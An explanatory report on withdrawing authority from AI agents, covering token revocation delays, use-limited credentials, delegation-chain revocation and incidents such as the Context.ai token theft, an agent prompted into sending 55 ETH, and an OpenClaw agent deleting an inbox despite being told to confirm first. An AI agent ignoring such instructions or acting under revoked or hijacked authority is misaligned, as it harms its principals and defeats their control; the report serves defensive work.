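# Safe exit for AI systems: revoking delegated authority and recovering control of assets and identities

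## What does an AI agent hold, and what does taking it back involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools and services as well as producing text. It may read a mailbox, change a database or pay a bill, and each of these requires access to something that belongs to someone else. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Its delegated authority is the set of permissions the principal has given it to act in the principal's name.

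Large companies now routinely give agents such authority. In a KPMG survey of more than 200 leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 53% reported adopting agents in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 67% of organisations in another survey had task-automation agents, and that responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented. Any of these agents may eventually need to be removed because a better one is available, it makes mistakes, or an attacker has taken it over. Somebody then has to withdraw its authority and return the accounts, keys and money to their owner without interrupting the work it did.

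### What the principal hands over

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it log in with an employee's account. The services it calls then cannot distinguish its actions from the employee's. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a vendor twice under a real employee's login, which security tools register as an authorised user doing an authorised task. This kind of borrowing seems to be common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, a release on a January 2026 survey, the head of Aembit, the security firm that paid for the survey, describes agents that inherit human permissions and run under shared accounts.

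The alternative is to give the agent its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that delegation should replace impersonation, with each access token naming both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. To withdraw the agent's access, a firm can then close the agent's own account while the employee keeps working. If the agent borrowed her account, the firm has to lock her out, or at least reissue her credentials, to remove the agent, and nobody can reliably tell her actions from the agent's in the logs.

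An agent proves its right to act with credentials, which include passwords, keys, certificates and tokens. An access token is a credential issued for limited use, which a service accepts in place of the owner's password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for issuing these tokens, the user approves a list of permissions on a consent screen and the service then issues the token to the application. Tokens expire automatically after a set time, but an agent with long tasks needs a way to renew them. An API key, a secret string that identifies a program to a service, often has no expiry date.

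The agent doesn't have to hold any of this directly. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that he has used an access broker, a program that grants agents access on demand without showing them the credentials. He also recommends giving each agent its own key, so that runaway use of a key can be traced to the agent responsible. That key can also be revoked without disrupting anyone else's access.

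An agent may have authority over money through a payment key with a spending limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the user wanted. According to South, the user signs an "Intent Mandate" for the general instruction and a "Cart Mandate" for the particular purchase, but for pre-authorised tasks the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions exactly. Revoking the agent's authority therefore also involves cancelling any standing mandate. A principal may also let the agent pass parts of the task and some of its authority to sub-agents, which can do the same in turn. The resulting sequence of grants is called a delegation chain.

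Holding a credential is different from having authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the scope of resources a party may access and effects it may produce, and a grant as the part of the user's authority that passes to an agent under stated conditions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. Withdrawing an agent's authority also doesn't by itself disable its credentials. If a manager ends an agent's assignment by email, the bank will still honour the agent's payment key, because the bank checks the key and has not been told about the email.

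### The invoice agent

Take an invented firm that has given its supplier invoices to an agent.

| What the agent has | Details |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Reads a mailbox that it shares with staff |
| Accounting system | Posts entries |
| Access tokens | Makes 5 calls a second, on tokens with a lifetime of 60 minutes |
| Payment key | Pays suppliers, up to a cap of $200,000 a day |
| Workload | Handles 400 invoices a day; the remaining staff can handle 100 |
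| Sub-agents | Two, one of them a document checker that the purchasing department also uses |
| Scheduled work | A payment run every night |

Surapani and colleagues order the parties to such an arrangement in five layers, from top to bottom: the human user, the operator, the main agent, the sub-agents and the tools. In this firm the user is a clerk in accounts, the operator is the firm itself, and the tools are the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment service. Authority passes downwards and should narrow at each step. The document checker complicates this order because it also has authority from purchasing, which has no complaint about the checker.

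### Four acts behind "switching it off"

Suppose the head of accounts finds that a supplier has received the same payment twice, and asks the IT department to switch the agent off. She could mean any of four acts. Stopping the process ends the running program. Revoking the agent's authority invalidates its credentials and grants before they expire. Recovering assets and identities puts accounts, keys and funds back under the owner's control. Undoing effects reverses what the agent did or, where that is impossible, compensates for it, for example with a refund. People can easily do one of these and assume the others are done too, and this mistake was central to several recent incidents.

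Context.ai, an AI company, ran an office suite in which agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 it found an intruder in its cloud environment and closed both the environment and the product. In April, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), it learned that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the closure, and appeared to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web infrastructure company. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai does not say when the intruder entered Vercel's Workspace, so this may have happened before the closure. But closing a server does not by itself cancel a token that Google issued, and Google will accept the token until it expires or someone revokes it. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) adds that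 Context.ai's browser extension had a separate OAuth grant to read a user's Google Drive files. A user who cancelled only the office suite's grant would have left the extension's grant in place.

Stopping an agent does not undo its actions either. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, watched her OpenClaw agent delete her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. She wrote in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that she could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent that it stopped only once she had killed all the processes on the machine. That ended the deletions but did not restore the messages, which would have to be recovered separately from the trash folder or a backup.

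In March 2025 an attacker got into the dashboard of AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, and prompted the agent to send away about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team paused the dashboard and moved to new servers and keys after the transfer. New keys protect whatever is left in a wallet, but they don't let the owner recover coins already sent to someone else's wallet.

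The clearest case of undoing without revoking involves an automated account with wide powers, not an AI agent. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for weaknesses. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers extracted a privileged token in late February, and the team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious release and redirect 76 of the 77 version tags in one Trivy component. Users' systems rely on these tags to fetch a given version. The team removed the malicious files about three hours later, but on 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions.

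The Aqua case also shows why recovering control doesn't undo the damage. Aqua regained its version tags and pointed them at safe code again, but by then the malicious code could have copied passwords and keys from any system that had run it. Restoring the tags couldn't protect secrets that had already been copied, so Aqua told users to treat every secret the malicious code could have reached as exposed and to replace it.

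If the firm ends the invoice agent's process, the payment key still works and tonight's payment run is still scheduled. Revoking the key does not recover the duplicate payment from the supplier. If the supplier refunds that payment but the firm has not revoked the key, an unauthorized person may still be able to use it.

### Safe exit and its three tests

The phrase "safe exit" has no settled definition. People in the field use related terms, such as revocation, de-provisioning, decommissioning and off-boarding, but each covers only part of the meaning. A safe exit could be defined in full as a withdrawal after which nothing can act under the old authority, the owner controls the assets and identities, and the service still meets a stated minimum. A firm can meet any one of these three conditions while failing the others.

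The authority test is met when nothing can act under the old authority. That covers the agent, its sub-agents, thieves with a copied token, and jobs the agent has already scheduled. A firm can present the old credentials to each service and see whether it refuses them, but some services keep accepting a revoked token for a while, and a queued payment may go out without any further check.

Under the control test, the owner must be able to use, change and pass on what the agent held. Locking the agent out is not enough. If the invoice agent had registered the firm on a supplier's website with a recovery address that only the agent could open, deleting that address would lock out both the agent and the firm. Similarly, AIXBT's team controlled its new keys but still could not access 55 ETH.

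The service test depends on a minimum level of service that someone must write down beforehand. Without the agent, the invented firm can process 100 of its 400 daily invoices. It passes with staff alone if its stated minimum is 100, perhaps the invoices closest to their due date, but fails if the minimum is 200, however clean the revocation was. Firms mostly choose this figure themselves, though the law influences it for some services.

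The tests do not require undoing the agent's effects, nor should they. A supplier may take weeks to refund a duplicate payment, and no one can make a leaked document secret again. If a safe exit required reversing such effects, many withdrawals of authority would never count as finished, including those where the danger had long passed.

South's account of off-boarding comes closest to a worked-out procedure. It treats an agent in a company much like a departing employee. South argues that revoking the agent's credentials is not enough, because its registration and trust relationships may survive as a dormant threat. The company should delete the agent's identity at its identity provider, the central system that authenticates the company's accounts. This invalidates every credential attached to that identity. The provider then notifies all the outside domains that rely on it, so that they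 remove the agent from their access lists. The company transfers or shuts down any resources the agent owned. On a consumer platform, the user starts the process, for example by deleting a custom agent.

This goes well beyond turning off a key and addresses both the authority test and the control test, but it is less clear how reliable it is. South writes of guaranteeing that the agent disappears from every connected system. However, the deletion command belongs to an extension of an account-management standard, and that extension was still an experimental draft when the paper came out. The same paper describes revocation down a delegation chain as largely unsolved. A signal helps only if the receiving service acts on it. The procedure also has no step for handling the 400 invoices that arrive the next morning.

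Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix told IT Brew that a firm should audit an agent's last 60 days of activity, map who depends on it and plan the replacement before disconnecting anything. For the invoice agent, the audit would find the nightly payment run and the purchasing department's use of the document checker, but it could easily miss a quarterly job. Bourgault would also deactivate the agent without fully removing it, and archive its prompts and settings so that the firm can restore it quickly. Will Pocknell of the solutions integrator Insight wants a clean-up so thorough that it is almost as if the agent had never existed. The firm can follow both recommendations by archiving the configuration, which gives access to nothing, and destroying the credentials and trust settings. It should also keep the logs, because nobody could trace the duplicate payment without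 them.

### How prepared organisations are

Few organisations have a formal process for decommissioning AI agents. The most direct evidence is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which reports on a January 2026 online survey with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Only 21% had such a process, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. They took more care at the start of an agent's life, when 59% clearly documented its purpose and 68% reviewed its permissions.

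The survey also covered what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 11% of respondents automatically block the action, 38% require a person's approval and 24% require a log entry. Firms that only log a payment learn of it afterwards, but a rule requiring approval can stop the payment if software enforces the hold. As many as 49% may therefore have some barrier in place, so PYMNTS is a little harsh in concluding from these figures that most companies have no automatic way to stop a straying agent.

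A firm cannot withdraw authority from an agent it doesn't know about. In the survey behind the release, 82% of enterprises had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% of all respondents had done so more than once. The release's headline presents this as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents in their systems, which is a different claim.

Token Security, which sells controls for agent identities, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in alarming answers. Respondents were probably biased the other way, towards reassuring ones. Some 68% said they were highly confident in their view of the agents they run, which means that at least half of the sample was confident despite having found an agent it did not know about. The share who fully retire their agents may likewise be lower than the 19% who are sure they do.

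## How long does a revoked credential keep working?

A credential can keep working after its owner revokes it, because the service that receives it often doesn't check its status with the issuer, the system that hands out tokens. In the invented firm, the issuer is the login server. The firm revokes the invoice agent's token there, but it is the accounting system that accepts or rejects the agent's next call. Notice of the revocation may reach the accounting system in less than a second, or it may never arrive.

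### Why services accept revoked tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for cancelling OAuth tokens, describes two common designs. One is a self-contained token, which carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The accounting system checks the signature and expiry time, then accepts the call without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But revoking the token changes nothing inside it, so the signature still passes the check.

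In the other design the token is only a reference number. The service has to send it to the issuer to learn what it permits, and the issuer can reply that the token is no longer valid. If the accounting system did this for every call, the invoice agent alone would cause 18,000 lookups an hour. Services therefore often store the issuer's answer and reuse it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the standard for these lookups, warns that a service relying on a stored answer may accept a token that the issuer has since revoked.

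Commercial products have the same gap. Okta, which sells identity software, offers a "kill switch" for AI agents. To use it, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but the ones it already holds work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. An administrator who stopped after the first three steps could leave the invoice agent running for up to an hour.

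### Four ways to shorten the delay

**Short lifetimes** need the least new machinery. An agent on a long task usually holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. When the firm revokes the refresh token, the agent can't renew, and its last access token soon expires. If the invoice agent's tokens lasted 5 minutes instead of 60, it would renew 12 times an hour and lose access within 5 minutes of a revocation. Short lifetimes don't help if the firm forgets to revoke the refresh token, or if the agent uses an API key with no expiry date. Opinions on what counts as short vary. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026), a draft standard for exchanging security notices, sets a 60-minute limit for its own short-lived tokens.

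**Checking with the issuer at intervals** limits how old a stored answer can be. The service sends the token to the issuer, learns whether it is active, and relies on that answer until the next check. With a check every 60 seconds, the accounting system would send 60 requests an hour for the invoice agent instead of 18,000. Richer forbids storing an answer beyond the token's expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive services store none, which increases traffic.

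**Pushing a notice** to every service takes two steps. Someone has to tell the issuer, and then the issuer has to tell the services. The OAuth revocation standard covers only the first step. An application sends the issuer a token it no longer needs, and the issuer invalidates it. Issuers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it for cleanup, for instance after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and say it is not generally meant to counter token theft. The application that holds the token has to send the request, and a hijacked agent can't be relied on to do that. The owner can still cancel the grant at the issuer by other means. *Global Token Revocation*, a draft by Parecki (2026), would also let a security tool or an outside identity provider ask the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

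Under the standard, the issuer returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for a string it doesn't recognise. A firm that submits the wrong token therefore also gets a success message, so the message can't replace the authority test. If the issuer replies that it is unavailable, the application must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

The Shared Signals standards cover the second step. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one system sends others signed notices about security events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines specific notices, including "session revoked" and "credential change", which can concern human or robotic users. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the approval of both in September 2025 and named Apple,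 IBM and Okta among the adopters. Its announcement describes systems communicating threats instantly.

The specifications don't guarantee that much. A service may collect its notices at intervals instead of receiving them by push, which brings back the delay of periodic checks. Whether the service must act on a notice or can treat it as information depends on the deployment. The listed credential types include passwords and certificates but not API keys, so two companies that want to send notices about an agent's API key have to agree on a label for it. Tulshibagwale and Deshpande's profile, which sets minimum requirements for senders and receivers, is not final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September to revise it and restart the review. The firm would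 have to ask each supplier what its service does when a notice arrives.

An issuer can **limit the number of uses** of a credential instead of setting a time limit. After n uses, the agent must request a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the firm has revoked the agent's authority. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, develops this idea by analogy with computer processors, whose cores keep private copies of shared data and have to refresh them at set points. He notes that South also proposed use-limited credentials.

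The service, rather than the agent, should count the credential's uses. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent's own program keeps the count and requests a renewal when the count reaches zero, but a hijacked agent might keep using the credential. If several services accept the same credential, they also need to share one count, because otherwise each would allow n uses.

### How many actions each remedy allows

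For each remedy, Parakhin gives an upper bound on the number of actions an agent can take after its principal revokes a credential. The agent's speed, v, is the number of actions it takes per unit of time. The table applies these bounds to the invoice agent, which makes 5 calls a second. It also shows the results of Parakhin's simulation, in which an agent performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

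| Remedy | Upper bound | Invoice agent | Simulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | v × lifetime | 18,000 (60 minutes) | 6,000 |
| Periodic checks | v × (network delay + check interval) | 350 (10 + 60 seconds) | 2,400 |
| Push | v × network delay | 50 (10 seconds) | 500 |
| Limited uses | n | 50 (n = 50) | 50 |

The worst case for expiry is a revocation just after the agent has received a fresh token. The token then works for another 3,600 seconds, which allows 18,000 calls at 5 calls a second. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the token has on average half its life left, enough for about 9,000 calls. For periodic checks, the worst case is a revocation just after the token has passed a check. The service doesn't check again for 60 seconds, and the revocation takes 10 seconds to propagate, so the token can keep working for up to 70 seconds, or 350 calls.

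A credential limited to n uses allows at most n calls after revocation. If the agent has already used k of them when the firm revokes its authority, n − k remain. A faster agent uses these up sooner but gets no more of them. At the invoice agent's speed, a 50-use limit is no better than a push that arrives in 10 seconds, because the agent makes 50 calls in that time. If it worked ten times as fast, it could make 500 calls before the push arrived, but still at most 50 with the limited credential.

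The counter increases traffic to the issuer. The invoice agent would use up a 50-use credential in 10 seconds, so it would renew 360 times an hour instead of once. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations need a renewal with 50-use credentials and 10% with 10-use credentials.

The push figure holds only if the notice arrives and the service acts on it. If the notice gets lost, the token works until it expires, and the bound returns to 18,000 calls. A firm that relies on pushes should also use short-lived tokens. With 5-minute tokens, a lost notice would allow at most 1,500 calls.

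The simulation adds little independent support for these formulas because it builds in the same assumptions, so an exact match mainly shows that the code is correct. In the scenario behind the table, a single agent synchronises sales records at a constant speed, and the credential is revoked at the first tick. One match also depends on a changed input. The scenario lists a network delay of 5 ticks and a check interval of 23, which gives 2,800 operations for periodic checks under Parakhin's formula. The paper gets 2,400 by using a delay of 1 tick for periodic checks, although it uses 5 for the push.

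The ranking depends heavily on circumstances, as two other scenarios show. In one, ten slow agents in a three-level chain lose their authority at tick 100. They performed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations with a push, 29.9 with expiry, 32.3 with a 60-use credential and 35.3 with periodic checks. Expiry did well because the 120-tick credentials had only 20 ticks left. In the other, monitoring software detects a sudden burst of activity and revokes the credentials itself. Periodic checks allowed 10.8 operations and a push allowed 108, because the next check came about two ticks after the revocation, while the push took ten. The simulation seems not to have applied the ten-tick network delay to the checks, so it is a poor guide to whether checks or pushes work better.

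Parakhin, the paper's sole author, works at Okta, which sells identity products for agents. He tested up to ten simulated agents, with no network failures, and leaves larger systems for later work. He concludes that agents that perform more than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials that expire after a set time. That threshold looks arbitrary, because the invoice agent runs at half that speed and could still make 18,000 calls.

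The limit of n applies to each credential separately, so the total grows along a delegation chain. If the invoice agent and its two sub-agents each held one 50-use credential, together they could make 150 calls. The bounds also don't measure harm, and Parakhin concedes that an attacker could pick the n most damaging operations. If the payment key had a 50-use limit, a single use could spend the whole daily cap of $200,000. The bounds also exclude actions that a service accepted before the revocation but has not yet carried out.

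### When the issuer cannot be reached

Every remedy depends on contact with the issuer at some point, so a service needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond. It can refuse the request (failing closed) or accept it (failing open).

Refusing keeps revoked agents out, but it also keeps out everyone else whose access depends on the same issuer. In the invented firm, that probably includes the accounts staff, who could no longer process invoices themselves. An attacker could then stop the firm's work just by overloading the issuer.

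If the service accepts calls when the issuer doesn't respond to a revocation check, work can continue through an outage, but revoked agents also keep their access. An attacker with a stolen token can exploit this by blocking the connection between the service and the issuer, so that the token still works after it has been revoked.

How soon an outage causes problems depends on the remedy. With self-contained tokens, nobody notices until the tokens expire, so the invoice agent could keep working for up to an hour. With a check every 60 seconds, the accounting system has to either accept or refuse credentials it can't check within a minute of the outage. The agent with the 50-use credential stops within 10 seconds. With pushed notices, nothing visibly fails, because a service that receives no notices normally operates as if nothing has been revoked. The firm would need to send a regular test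 message to detect a broken connection.

### How web certificates moved to short lifetimes

Web browsers faced this choice for years. A web certificate links a site's name to its key, and the browser verifies the issuer's signature on it much as a service verifies a self-contained token. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers could check for revocation by querying the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). When no answer came, most browsers opened the site anyway, because refusing would have let one issuer's outage block every site that used its certificates. But an attacker in a position to impersonate a site could often block the query too.

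A site could opt for stricter checking by requesting a certificate marked "Must Staple", which required the site to attach a recent signed statement from the issuer that the certificate was still good. A browser that honoured the mark would refuse to connect if the statement was missing. ISRG, the non-profit behind the free certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, reported that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested the mark. Let's Encrypt stopped accepting such requests on 7 May 2025.

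Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query showed the issuer which site a visitor at a given internet address was opening. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, which don't reveal what anyone is visiting. Other issuers have also moved away from OCSP. heise online's *Schedule published* reports that the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers set common rules, had already made OCSP optional and the lists compulsory. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its own OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some customers still depended on it, according to its *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

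A certificate with a stolen key may remain in use until it expires, because certificate revocation "doesn't work very well", according to *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025* (Aas, 2025). This was the main argument for short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt made certificates with a lifetime of 160 hours, just over six days, generally available in January 2026. They contain no address at which a browser could check for revocation, so users wait for them to expire. Google Trust Services also issues short-lived certificates (Help Net Security, *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*).

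Sites still have to opt in to six-day certificates, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because not every subscriber has automated renewals (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The default lifetime will fall from 90 to 45 days over the next few years.

Agents need much shorter credential lifetimes than websites do. With a 160-hour token, the invoice agent could make 2.88 million calls after a revocation. But shorter lifetimes also leave less time to repair a failed issuer. A site that renews its six-day certificate two days early can withstand a one-day outage, while an agent with 5-minute tokens loses access within minutes. Short lifetimes therefore move the choice between refusing and accepting from every call to every renewal, when the agent gets no new token unless the issuer responds.

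### Different rules for different actions

A firm can use different rules for different tasks. Parakhin recommends pushes for financial operations, expiry for bulk updates, periodic checks for analysis and limited uses for very fast agents. For the invoice agent, it makes sense to choose by comparing the harm one wrongly accepted call could do with the harm from one wrongly refused.

The firm can let an agent keep reading the shared mailbox on the token's signature alone until the token expires, provided its lifetime is short. A revoked agent might see a few more invoices, but it has probably been reading similar ones for months. For routine entries in the accounting system, the firm could allow a grace period. If the system normally checks every 60 seconds but accepts the last good answer for another 5 minutes during an outage, the maximum number of calls a revoked agent could make rises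 from 350 to 1,850. Short outages would then not interrupt work, and an attacker who blocked the checks would gain a few minutes of access rather than indefinite access.

The firm should run a fresh check every time an entry releases an invoice for payment, and refuse the entry if no answer comes. This is safer here than pushing notices, as Parakhin proposes, because a lost notice leaves the token working, while a lost check only delays a payment. At 400 invoices a day, it would add roughly 400 checks. The firm should also give a few staff an emergency login that doesn't depend on the issuer, so that they can release urgent payments by hand during an outage. It has to guard that login closely and test it regularly, since anyone who steals it can bypass these checks.

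## How is authority withdrawn from sub-agents without stopping legitimate work?

When the firm withdraws the invoice agent's authority, the agent's two sub-agents should lose the permissions they got through it. But the purchasing department still needs one of the sub-agents, the document checker. The firm therefore has to know where each of the checker's permissions came from and be able to cancel only those that came through the invoice agent.

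### How authority passes down a chain

Suppose the invoice agent can read and post entries in the accounting system, but the checker only needs to read today's invoices. The agent should give the checker a narrower token than its own. South describes two ways to make one. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent asks the issuer for the narrower token. This keeps control in one place and makes revocation simpler, but every handover has to wait for the issuer. With Macaroons and Biscuits, two newer token formats, the agent can add the restrictions without contacting the issuer. The checker can narrow the token again and pass it to its own agent, even while the login server is down.

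Revocation down a chain, which South calls "largely unsolved", is hardest with these offline tokens. If a user cancels the main agent's access, no clear mechanism extends the cancellation to offline tokens that other agents may already have passed on. The issuer may not know those tokens exist. Replacing its signing key would disable them, but it would also disable every other token the issuer has ever signed, including the ones purchasing relies on.

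Besides short lifetimes, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests putting a reference to the parent token in every token. A service could then follow the references up the chain and refuse the call if it finds a revoked token, which would let the firm cut off any branch of the chain. But the checks take longer as the chain gets deeper, and the firm loses the main advantage of offline tokens.

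South looks instead to standard notices and commands, such as OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider order a service to end a user's session. That helps only with services the provider knows about, and a sub-agent may have taken its token elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may also have been used to create another token or start a job that no longer checks the original.

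### Two opposite errors

If the firm revoked everything below the invoice agent, purchasing's documents would go unchecked. The firm could instead leave the checker alone because purchasing needs it, but the checker might then keep a token for the shared invoice mailbox that it got only from the invoice agent, and anyone who controlled the checker could go on reading the mail.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) propose *VERA*, a method for withdrawing grants between AI agents. They classify withdrawing too much authority (over-revocation) as a failure of availability and correctness, and withdrawing too little (under-revocation) as a failure of security.

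Under-revocation is harder to avoid once a chain of agents extends outside the firm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that an organisation can act on every agent in a system it governs alone, but not on every agent in a system it shares with other organisations. Suppose the checker sends foreign-language documents to a translation agent at another company. The firm can't close that agent's account, so it has to rely on the other company to act, or on each service to refuse the agent's calls.

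If the checker uses one API key for both departments, the firm can't cancel it for only one, so the checker needs a separate credential for each grant.

### Eight ways to revoke a grant

Database designers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. In 2001, Åsa Hagström and co-authors classified how database systems handled revocation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) restates the classification, which has three dimensions with two options each, giving eight revocation schemes.

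| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Propagation: what happens to those further down the chain? | Local: they keep their rights. Global: they lose rights that depended on the revoked grant. |
| Dominance: what happens to the recipient's grants from others? | Weak: they stay. Strong: they go too, if the others depend on the revoker for their own authority. |
| Resilience: how does the revocation take effect? | Delete: the system removes the grant. Negative: it adds a block, which someone can lift later. |

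A local revocation suits a planned replacement. Cramer and colleagues give the example of an employee who moves to another position, where it makes sense to keep the permissions he gave to others. The system deletes the grant to him and the grants he made, then reissues the ones he made in the revoker's name. If the firm replaces the invoice agent with a better one, it can take over the grants to the sub-agents so that they can keep working. Local revocation would be a bad choice after a hijacking, because the firm might reissue grants that the attacker had made, so a global revocation is safer in that case.

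Dominance matters when the checker has several grants for the same permission. Suppose the invoice agent, its second sub-agent and purchasing have each given the checker access to the supplier files. If the invoice agent revokes its grant weakly, the checker keeps the other two. A strong revocation also removes the second sub-agent's grant, because that sub-agent got its authority from the invoice agent, but it leaves purchasing's grant in place, because purchasing doesn't depend on the invoice agent.

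A negative revocation is useful while the head of accounts investigates the duplicate payment, because she can lift the block if the agent turns out to be harmless. But software may differ on whether a block overrides other grants. Hagström and co-authors left this open. Cramer and colleagues assume that a block doesn't override them, so one from accounts would leave purchasing's grant to the checker active. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) instead describes a lasting revocation as a negative permission with higher priority. Under that rule, a block that accounts meant only for its own work could also stop purchasing's work.

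### Working out who loses authority

VERA draws each grant as an arrow from giver to receiver. An agent has a permission if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root, a party whose authority the services accept from the start. In the invented firm, the root is the firm itself. To find out who loses a permission, VERA lists everyone the root can reach, removes the withdrawn grants, and makes the list again. With G for all the grants and R for the withdrawn ones, the rule is:

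lost(R) = reach(G) − reach(G without R)

An agent loses a permission only if every chain of grants that gave it the permission includes a withdrawn grant. This has the same effect as a weak global deletion.

Suppose the firm has given the invoice agent and purchasing access to the supplier files. The invoice agent has passed this access to the second sub-agent and the checker. Purchasing has also passed it to the checker, which has passed it to the translation agent. If the firm withdraws its grant to the invoice agent, only the invoice agent and the second sub-agent lose access. Purchasing, the checker and the translation agent keep it because a chain of grants still connects them to the firm.

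The invoice mailbox needs a separate graph. It has the same arrows except those to and from purchasing, which has no authority over the mailbox. If the firm withdraws its grant to the invoice agent in this graph, no other path leads to the checker or the translation agent, so all four agents lose access. The checker then loses access to the mailbox but keeps its access to the supplier files.

The table compares VERA with two simpler methods. A full cascade removes the recipient of the withdrawn grant and every agent below it. An in-house cascade does the same but stops at the firm's boundary.

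| Permission | Withdrawn grant | Should lose access | Full cascade removes | In-house cascade removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier files | Firm to invoice agent | Invoice agent, second sub-agent | All four agents | All except the translation agent |
| Supplier files | Invoice agent to checker | Nobody | Checker, translation agent | Checker |
| Supplier files | Both grants to checker | Checker, translation agent | Checker, translation agent | Checker |
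| Mailbox | Firm to invoice agent | All four agents | All four agents | All except the translation agent |

The third row shows why simultaneous withdrawals must be worked out together. The checker has grants from the invoice agent and purchasing, so withdrawing either one alone removes nobody's access. A program that worked out the two withdrawals separately and combined the results would also remove nobody, although the checker has no grant left. The program avoids this error if it removes both grants before it makes the second list, or removes one and updates the graph before considering the other. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs and found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

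Another experiment used workflows in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. It ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded 2,000 delegation decisions. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. Across 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant, a full cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA always kept the agent and the full cascade always removed it.

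VERA's perfect score means little, because the experiment used VERA's own rule to define the right answer. The simpler methods' scores are more informative, but Liu and colleagues chose the workflows, and the 20 repeats add no new arrangements of agents. They also examined 28 applications by other developers. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 contained a step with more than one predecessor, so sharing may be common in real systems. However, these graphs show how control passes between steps in a program, which does not always mean that one agent gives another authority.

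A service at another company needs a way to check VERA's answer without seeing the firm's whole graph. Under VERA, the giver's organisation signs each grant, and the receiver's organisation signs a complete list of the grants the receiver has accepted. If the firm claimed that the checker had lost all its authority but left out purchasing's grant, the signed list would expose the omission. In the tests, the services reject forged or incomplete evidence. But these checks work only for withdrawals that have reached the service. Liu and colleagues leave delivery to other systems, so withdrawals are subject to the same delays as those for a single credential.

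The rule also assumes that one source of authority is enough. If the firm required both accounts and purchasing to approve the checker, losing either approval should stop it, and VERA's calculation would be wrong. VERA also doesn't separate the right to use a permission from the right to pass it on, whereas Cramer and colleagues do. Purchasing might let the checker read the supplier files but not pass that access on. If accounts then withdrew its grant, the checker should keep its access, but the translation agent should lose it.

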